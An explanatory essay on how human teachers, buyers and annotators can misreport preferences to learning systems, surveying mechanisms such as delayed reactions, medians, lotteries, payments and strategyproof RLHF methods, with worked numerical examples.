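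The teacher has to know what the learner already knows. When four simulated teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, the number rose to about 22. It fell to 19 when the robot began each turn by showing the teacher something it had learned in their absence. Such reminders also helped 101 human teachers, but only slightly. Mirenzi and Admoni didn't report how those people's lessons compared with questions chosen by the robot, so their evidence for the halving comes only from simulated teachers.

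A learner can also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of example. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If it is acceptable, a "literal" person, who is only trying to reach the goal, takes the grass or the pavement equally often. A "pedagogic" person always takes the grass, to show the robot that it's fine.

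Suppose grass is initially equally likely to be acceptable or off limits, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that expects a literal person lowers the probability that grass is acceptable to one in three. A robot that expects a teacher concludes that grass is off limits. If the person was only walking, the second robot is now certain of a conclusion that has a one-in-three chance of being false, and it has no reason to ask again.

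Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. If U(person, robot) is their shared payoff, then

U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The left-hand inequality holds because a pedagogic person adapts their behaviour to help a literal robot. The right-hand one holds because a literal robot is, by definition, the best partner for a literal person.

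They then tested both robots on routes that 60 people had taken across a grid of coloured tiles. Some colours took away points, and the robot had to infer which ones. Some of the participants knew that a learner would study their route and that the learner's score would add to their bonus. Even with these people, the robot that expected people to teach did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference could be due to chance. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did, but this explained only part of the robot's poor performance. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's routes much better did not improve its inferences.

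Taking people's answers literally is less safe when they exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who prefers short replies by half a unit should choose them 62% of the time. If the user exaggerates by choosing them 95% of the time, a literal learner will estimate the preference at about three units, and may shorten replies by leaving out something the user needs. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover this user, because it assumes that the teaching helps a literal learner. A learner could correct for exaggeration, but only with a rough estimate of its size.

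People do adjust their answers in this way. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned. People who heard that it mainly counted likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who heard that it mainly tracked listening time. Nearly half the participants said they also adapt their behaviour on the platforms they normally use. Some ignore things they like so that the platform won't recommend too many similar ones. These users want good recommendations, but a platform that takes their behaviour at face value will misjudge their tastes.

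### Refusing a fair price

The customer who wants a lower price is harder to learn from. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer and sets each price using the buyer's earlier decisions. Each offer is a membership query about whether the item is worth at least that price to the buyer. Websites that sell advertising space are often in this position, because many of their auctions attract only one bidder.

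Suppose the item is worth $10 to the buyer and the price is $8. The price stays at $8 if the buyer accepts, but drops to $6 for good if the buyer refuses. Let γ be the value today of a dollar gained next round. Accepting is worth 2/(1 − γ) in total and refusing is worth 4γ/(1 − γ), so a false refusal pays whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9, refusing is worth $36 and accepting is worth $20.

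Ordinary learning algorithms are easy to exploit in this way. If the buyer accepts only prices below $1, the algorithm correctly learns that higher prices earn nothing, and the faster it learns, the sooner the buyer gets the low price.

The seller's loss depends on the buyer's patience, which Amin and colleagues measure by an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 10 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. They define the loss as the gap between the seller's revenue and what the best fixed price would earn from a truthful buyer. Their simplest method, for a buyer whose value never changes, starts at the highest price and lowers it a little after each refusal. Over T rounds, it loses at most on the order of √T/(1 − γ), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. When the buyer's value varies, they use long test periods, in which a buyer who lies must give up many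 good purchases.

They also prove that, whatever method the seller uses, some buyer can make the seller lose at least one-twelfth of the top price for every round of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9, this minimum is less than the price of one item. But if the buyer doesn't discount the future, the horizon is the whole series of sales, so the average loss per round never falls below one-twelfth of the top price.

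A seller gains nothing by learning from a fully patient buyer, who cares only about the total number of purchases and their total cost. The seller's algorithm leads to a pair of these totals for each value the buyer might have, and the buyer can get any pair by acting like someone with the corresponding value. The algorithm is therefore equivalent to a menu that the seller could have offered at the start without learning anything.

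The seller can still get truthful answers by drawing every price at random from a fixed distribution. The buyer's decisions then don't affect later prices, so the buyer only loses money by refusing a good offer. The seller soon has an accurate estimate of what the buyer will pay, but using that estimate to set prices gives a patient buyer a reason to lie again.

### Reacting slowly

If the buyer is less patient, the seller can use the answers as long as it waits. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, have the learner delay its reaction to every answer by D rounds. If the teacher can gain at most 1 per round, a lie told now is worth at most

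γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, a delay of 51 rounds keeps this below 0.05. The buyer will then refuse an offer only if they would gain less than 0.05 by accepting it, so they answer falsely only at prices close to the item's true value. The learner no longer needs to know why the buyer lies, and can treat the lies like answers from a user who is unreliable near their spending limit.

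An error-tolerant search can then find the value. Suppose the value is $60, and the seller knows only that it lies between $0 and $100. The seller tests $50, and the buyer refuses in the hope of a lower price. The delay is long enough that the buyer would not give up a gain of more than $25, so the seller concludes only that the value is below $75. The seller next tests $37.50 with a tolerance of $18.75. Refusing would now mean giving up a gain of $22.50, which exceeds the tolerance, so the buyer accepts, and the seller concludes that the value is at least $18.75.

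Each test leaves three-quarters of the range instead of half. Narrowing the range to a dollar takes 17 tests, compared with 7 for a truthful buyer. The delays add many more rounds, because the tolerance shrinks with the range and a smaller tolerance requires a longer wait. At γ = 0.9, the whole search takes about 1,000 rounds. In the meantime, the seller charges a price low enough that the buyer will certainly accept. If the seller doesn't know γ, Haghtalab and colleagues run several searches at once, each with twice the delay of the one before.

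The method is less practical for an assistant. A user who corrected a mistake would see the assistant repeat it for the next 50 rounds, even if the user had never lied. At γ = 0.99, which might describe someone who expects to use the assistant for a long time, the delay rises to 757 rounds.

### Acting like someone else

A patient teacher who lies often does best by consistently acting like a person with different preferences. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two sites. An intruder who enters an unguarded site gains 3 at site A or 1 at site B, and the defender loses 1 either way. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time, so the intruder gains an average of 0.75 at either site.

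Now suppose the intruder has always behaved as though both sites were equally valuable. The defender divides the guard's time evenly, and the intruder attacks A for an average gain of 1.5. The defender's average loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

The defender would also have divided the guard's time evenly if it had known nothing about the intruder, so it gained nothing by asking questions. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, at least one of the intruder's best lies always leads the defender to a strategy it would have chosen without any information about the intruder. More observations won't expose the lie, because an intruder who really valued the sites equally would behave in the same way.

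The defender can do better by planning for the lie. Suppose it commits to guarding B only 49% of the time whenever the intruder appears to value the sites equally. An intruder who really did would then attack B. One who is pretending must also attack B to avoid exposing the lie, and gains only about 0.5, less than it would by being honest. This removes the gain from one particular lie. For security games, Gan and colleagues give an efficient way to compute the best policy of this kind. For games in general, *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that even approximating the best policy is computationally intractable. The problem becomes tractable if the learner may randomize its responses and requires that honesty always be the teacher's best choice.

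*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner who treats any preferences as possible and does what seems best given the answers. By lying, the teacher can bring about any outcome that leaves the learner with at least what it could have guaranteed itself without asking, and can efficiently compute which preferences to fake. One of the paper's examples amounts to dividing a dollar. If the teacher could get 10 cents elsewhere, a learner who knows this offers 10 cents and keeps 90. If the teacher always acts as though they could get a whole dollar elsewhere, they end up with all of it.

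A cleverer learner can't always avoid this. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) let each side choose its long-run strategy while taking the other's into account. They construct a case in which only one side knows everyone's preferences, and no stable pair of strategies gives the less informed side what it could get with full knowledge. Either it never learns enough, or it can't use what it learns because the other side would respond by hiding the information. They attribute earlier, more optimistic results to the assumption that at least one side doesn't respond optimally to the other's strategy. When neither side starts with full knowledge, the less informed one sometimes does better, so a user who is still working out their own preferences may have less of an advantage.

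Imitation doesn't always harm the learner. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player pretends to value cooperation. This reassures the other player enough that they cooperate too, and both end up better off.

### Paying for the truth

Auctioneers can often make honest bidding the best strategy by choosing a suitable payment rule. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $50 to a bidder. Bidding $60 instead of $50 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $50 and $60, and the bidder then pays more than the item is worth to them. If they bid $40, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and they lose an item they could have bought for less than $50. A seller with a single buyer can get the same effect by asking the buyer to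 state a value, then drawing a price at random and requiring the buyer to purchase at that price if it is no higher than the stated value.

This works for a single sale, but if the seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's minimum price, bidders again have a reason to bid low. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys how bidders can manipulate such sellers. Amin and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers have done so in search auctions, at the seller's expense.

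Payments of this kind rarely suit the oversight of AI systems. A bidder wants a particular item, knows what it is worth and pays for it if they win. An overseer's answer may influence a system's behaviour in millions of later cases, many of which affect other people, so it is hard to say what a false answer is worth or what payment would offset it. Developers can pay overseers for matching known answers, but developers mostly need answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Paying overseers for agreeing with each other rewards them for guessing what the others will say.

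### When does an overseer have a motive to lie?

Gan, Guo and colleagues point out that a teacher has no reason to mislead a learner with exactly the same goal. Someone teaching their own email assistant is close to this situation. They may still exaggerate a preference if the assistant learns too slowly, or hide one if it overreacts, as some of Cen and colleagues' participants did on other platforms. Improving how the assistant reacts would remove the motive.

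A teacher has more reason to answer falsely when the learner serves someone else's interests. If a retailer's shopping assistant uses a customer's answers to set discounts, the customer has a reason to understate what they are willing to pay. An employee whose answers will determine future workloads has a reason to overstate how long each task takes. A paid annotator who will never use the resulting model has little reason to steer it, so careless answers are a more likely problem than false ones. An annotator with strong views might still try to outweigh the others.

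Cen and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to detect strategic answers. A developer can ask randomly chosen groups of people the same questions but tell each group something different about how the system will use their answers. If the groups answer differently, their answers depend on something besides what the questions are meant to measure. The test can't identify which individuals are answering strategically, and it will miss people who don't believe what the developer tells them.

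## What if several teachers compete to steer the result?

Five colleagues share an assistant and have to agree on how detailed its reports should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ideal levels are 10, 20, 30, 80 and 90, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own. If the assistant averages honest answers, it sets the level at 46. The colleague who wants 80 could raise this to 50 by answering 100, or the one who wants 30 could lower it to 40 by answering 0.

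If everyone reasons this way, three people answer 0, two answer 100, and the average is 40. Nobody can then get a result they prefer by changing only their own answer. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out all such stable outcomes for averages and similar formulas, and concludes that extreme exaggeration is inevitable.

The median of the honest answers is 30. The colleague who wants 80 can't raise it by answering 100, because 80 is already above the median, and an answer below 30 would only move the median further from 80. Answering honestly is therefore each person's best choice, whatever the others do.

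The median achieves this because it doesn't depend on how far people are from it. The two colleagues who want 80 and 90 would have just as much influence if they wanted 31 and 32. If dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, this does no harm, since the five distances add up to 140 for the median and 156 for the average. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the total is 6,600 for the median and 5,320 for the average, so the average is better.

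The median can also produce a level that everyone considers too high. If all five colleagues answer 100, no one can change the result alone. Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that averaging has only one stable outcome on a single scale, and that no other outcome would suit everyone at least as well.

A designer can adjust the median by adding fixed answers, known as phantom voters. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the median of all nine answers is 40. Exaggeration produced the same result, but now people can answer honestly. As *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) explains, the economist Hervé Moulin proved that the truthful rules for a single scale are medians of this kind. His theorem assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it.

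Taking a separate median for each of several scales also works if the scales are independent, but it fails when the values have to add up to a fixed total. For example, if three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero.

### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voting rules can't avoid this problem in general. Suppose a rule without any randomness picks a winner from people's rankings of some options. If at least three options can win and people may have any ranking, then either one particular person always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or someone can sometimes get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. With only two possible winners, a majority vote avoids both problems.

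Reward models can have the same weakness. When annotators compare every pair of options, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled answers ranks the options by how many comparisons each one wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose three annotators rank draft A above B above C, and two rank B above A above C. A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If the two who favour B falsely claim to prefer C to A, A wins only six and B comes first with seven. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that annotators can gain from such false answers when a learner pools their comparisons without modelling how they differ.

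The theorem doesn't show that opportunities to lie are common, that the gains are large, or that anyone would notice them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions that voters may have less reason to lie if they don't know how others will vote or which rule will apply. It adds that designers often can't guarantee that voters won't know these things, just as they can't keep a computer secure merely by hiding how it works.

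A designer can work around the theorem by relying on restricted preferences, as the median does, by using chance, by charging people for their influence, or by accepting a small incentive to lie.

### How much one annotator can change

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies these incentives when a developer trains a model on several annotators' comparisons. Each of k annotators has their own reward function, a weighted sum of d known features, and answers n comparisons chosen in advance. Honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic annotator picks false weights and answers as someone with those weights would. The developer wants to find the behaviour with the highest average reward using a strategyproof method. Under such a method, no annotator can expect to gain from false weights, whatever the others report.

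Existing methods are not strategyproof. In an example adapted from the paper, one annotator cares only about detail and another only about friendliness. Draft A scores 0.5 on both, while draft B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. With honest answers, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so B wins. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Annotators can also manipulate a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off annotator, by pretending to be badly off under a draft they want to avoid.

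The damage can be much greater. Suppose nine of ten annotators value draft A at 1 and draft B at 0, while the tenth very slightly prefers B. B also has a decorative border that nobody cares about. If the tenth annotator pretends to value the border at slightly more than 9, B wins and the group loses nearly all the benefit it would have got from A. This works only because the other nine annotators' preferences are mild compared with the strongest the method will accept. A tighter limit on each annotator's weights would reduce the damage, but it would also understate preferences that really are strong.

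### The price of truthfulness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method can fall short of the best possible average reward by at least

(k − 1) / k

in the worst case, when that best average is about 1. With ten annotators, the shortfall is 90%, and more data doesn't reduce it.

The proof turns elections into reward-learning problems. Each annotator values their favourite option at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof learner would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so by Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem it must always follow one annotator or choose between only two options. If the ten annotators all have different favourites but the same second choice, following one of them gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost 10. Picking the annotator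 at random doesn't help, because each favourite is nearly worthless to the other nine.

According to the paper's abstract, any strategyproof method "must perform k-times worse", but this is a worst-case result. If all the annotators had similar preferences, obeying any one of them would work well.

### A median for each feature

To avoid this bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the model can adjust the average amount of each feature without affecting the others. Their algorithm fits separate weights to each annotator's answers and estimates a margin of error for them. It then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians those margins allow.

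If the learner knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the algorithm would be strategyproof. For each feature, only the sign of the median matters, because the model provides as much as possible of a feature with a positive median and as little as possible of one with a negative median. An annotator who likes friendliness can't help their cause by exaggerating, and would only harm it by pretending to dislike friendliness. With a limited number of answers, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, at most on the order of

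c × √(d/n)

where c is larger when an annotator's comparisons leave some possible behaviours poorly tested. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound.

The assumption that the model can set each feature independently is demanding, since a reply can't be both very short and very detailed. The same difficulty arises with a median for each item in a budget.

The bound on lost reward has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). The proof that the first part vanishes as more annotators take part assumes that the median approaches the average, which isn't true when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60% of people give emoji a weight of −1 and 40% give them a weight of +3. The average is +0.6, so emoji increase total reward, but the median stays at −1 however many people the developer asks.

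Even when the median and the average agree, the bound requires an enormous amount of data. With 20 features, reducing the first part of the bound to 0.1 takes 2,000 annotators, before counting other factors. Reducing the second part to 0.1 then takes eight billion comparisons from each annotator. The algorithm may need far less data in practice, but the paper contains no experiments.

### Drawing lots

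Another truthful method is to pick an annotator at random for each decision and do what that person would choose. An annotator's answer matters only if they are picked, and then they get exactly what they asked for, so lying gains them nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, a single model can match or closely approximate this lottery's average effect on everyone.

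They also prove that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof if annotators choose their preferred option every time, and if the model faces the same mix of questions as in training and chooses at random with the probabilities it learned. This is consistent with the example of drafts A, B and C, because the learner there always picked the overall winner. If the model instead chooses at random within each pair, a false vote for C over A leaves the people who cast it worse off on balance. Reinforcement learning can push a model further towards its highest-scoring replies, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

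The lottery ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose nine users would each gain 1 from a data-sharing feature and a tenth user would lose 100. The lottery turns the feature on 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible total utility. However, the loss was limited on four sets of real preferences, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. On the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, the lottery, pooled training and the model with the highest total utility each left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of utility prevents this, but gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly a model treats them.

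### Payments, reputations and separate models

Payments can make honesty worthwhile while still taking into account how strongly people feel. The standard approach charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. In the example with detail and friendliness, the annotator who lied gained 0.25 and the other annotator lost 0.5, so a charge of 0.5 would outweigh the gain from lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) proves that, when training maximizes total welfare and nobody pays, groups have an incentive to misreport in most circumstances.

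Developers normally pay annotators instead of charging them, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say such schemes are often impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to methods that reward honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. One of them, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. Such payments may motivate a careless annotator, but they would have to be large to sway someone who cares a great deal about what the model does.

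Teachers can also be rewarded with influence. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) give more weight to annotators whose earlier answers proved accurate, so those who answer falsely lose influence later. The average loss per round falls to zero over time, and they show that this isn't true of simple averages or medians in their setting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends this approach to cases where the platform can collect only limited feedback, with a total loss that grows in proportion to √T over T rounds. But measuring accuracy requires a right answer, which questions of value may lack. On those questions, such a system could wrongly rate an honest minority as unreliable and gradually silence it.

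A developer can also avoid the competition by training separate models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how to learn a reward model for each person or cluster of similar people, and separately proposes a way of combining feedback that gives people reason to answer truthfully. Someone with their own model has little reason to distort it, but each model has less data. Dividing the same comparisons equally among ten clusters makes typical estimation errors about three times as large. Separate models also can't settle decisions that affect everyone, such as who gets a kidney.

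### When people have to live with their choices

People's actions can be more honest than their answers, because they bear the consequences of what they do. In a multi-principal assistance game, a robot observes several people pursuing their own goals, infers what they want, and then acts for the group. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that Gibbard's results apply here too if people care mainly about what the robot does afterwards. People may then act against their own preferences to influence the robot.

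Suppose an office robot watches what each person orders for lunch, records their most frequent order as a vote, and chooses one dish for a party. If someone's favourite dish is worth 10 to them and their next choice 9, they lose at least 1 each time they order something other than their favourite. To change their recorded vote, they must do this on at least half the days. Over 21 days they would lose at least 11, which is more than the 10 they could gain at the party, so they do better by ordering honestly.

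The robot can use any rule for combining the votes, because the lunches are what deter lying. But if it then chooses 100 meals, the possible gain from lying is 100 times as large, and honesty is guaranteed only after more than 2,000 days of lunches. An annotator who spends a few seconds on an answer that may influence millions of replies has much less to lose by lying, relative to the possible gain.

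A smaller penalty for lying still discourages it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), three people vote among three options, and ties are broken at random. When they only announce their votes, a person could have a reason to lie for one-third of all possible preferences. If each person also receives the option they vote for once, as with a single lunch, this falls to one-ninth. In a grid world with two simulated people, however, one became honest only when that person cared over 100 times as much about their own demonstration as about the robot's later behaviour.

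Honest actions also don't reveal everything the robot needs. If one person values three dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second dish has the highest total, but neither person would order it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues suggest serving each person a dish only the first time they choose it, which encourages them to work through their whole ranking.

### Are annotators voters?

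Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already make collective choices when they pool people's answers, and should use social choice theory to make them deliberately. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner. A less obvious problem is that adding a near-copy of an option can change the winner. In the earlier Borda example, A beats B by 8 points to 7 when everyone is honest. If a near-copy of B is added and everyone ranks it just below the original, B wins by 12 to 11. Chatbots often produce near-identical replies, so a developer could change the result this way without meaning to.

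One objection is that an answer may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine answers. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear which judgement is right, because the inconsistent annotators may also have had different values. Conitzer and colleagues warn that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

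Annotators may also have no right to a vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's judgement, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority of their own. If a developer hires people to apply written guidelines, an answer based on the annotator's own values instead is an error, even if it is sincere. Social choice theory is most useful for questions that people have a right to decide, and for those questions, who takes part matters as much as the voting rule.

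Even a rule that gives participants no reason to lie doesn't stop whoever collects the answers from manipulating the result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) considers a collector who decides which person judges which response. Suppose one participant is strict about health and lenient about politics, another is the reverse, and each has time for one question. If the collector gives both the topic they are strict about, the model learns to be strict. If they get the other topic, it learns to be lenient. Both participants answer honestly and contribute one answer each in either case, so counting contributions won't reveal the manipulation. Assigning questions at random would take this choice away from the collector.

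### Telling strategy from disagreement

There appears to be no published experiment in which people labelling AI outputs had a motive to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues' results are purely theoretical, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used existing answers to calculate what each method would do. Cen and colleagues found that even users expected to be naive, such as older people, adapted their behaviour to a music recommender, but those users weren't competing with one another.

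The closest evidence on competition is a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann (2021), *Mean versus median voting in multi-dimensional budget allocation problems. A laboratory experiment*, in which people voted on how to divide money among public projects. When the rule averaged the proposals and the best strategy was easy to identify, people exaggerated as the theory predicts. The results were more mixed when the rule used a median adjusted to fit the budget, under which the theory predicts that people will often be honest. Annotators rarely know the rule or one another's answers, so they may exaggerate less.

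Ordinary labels can't show whether an annotator who always rejects long replies sincerely hates them or is trying to outweigh the other annotators. Cen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a developer could look for strategic answers by telling random groups different things about how their answers will be used. For example, it could tell one group that it will use the average rating, and another that it will follow one randomly chosen person's rating. If the first group gives more extreme ratings, some of its members are probably exaggerating.

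Such a test needn't be large. Suppose exaggeration moves ratings an average of 10 points further from the middle of a 100-point scale, and people's distances from the middle normally have a standard deviation of 15 points. About 35 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would have to use the answers as promised, or annotators would learn to ignore what it tells them.

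Another way for the developer to detect strategic answers is to check whether a person's answer depends on what they expect others to say. The colleague who wants a detail level of 30 has a reason to answer 0 if they expect the others to ask for more, and 100 if they expect them to ask for less. Someone answering honestly would say 30 in both cases, unless learning what the others want changes their mind. To tell a change of mind from a strategic answer, the developer can also ask for a setting that will affect only that person's own reports.
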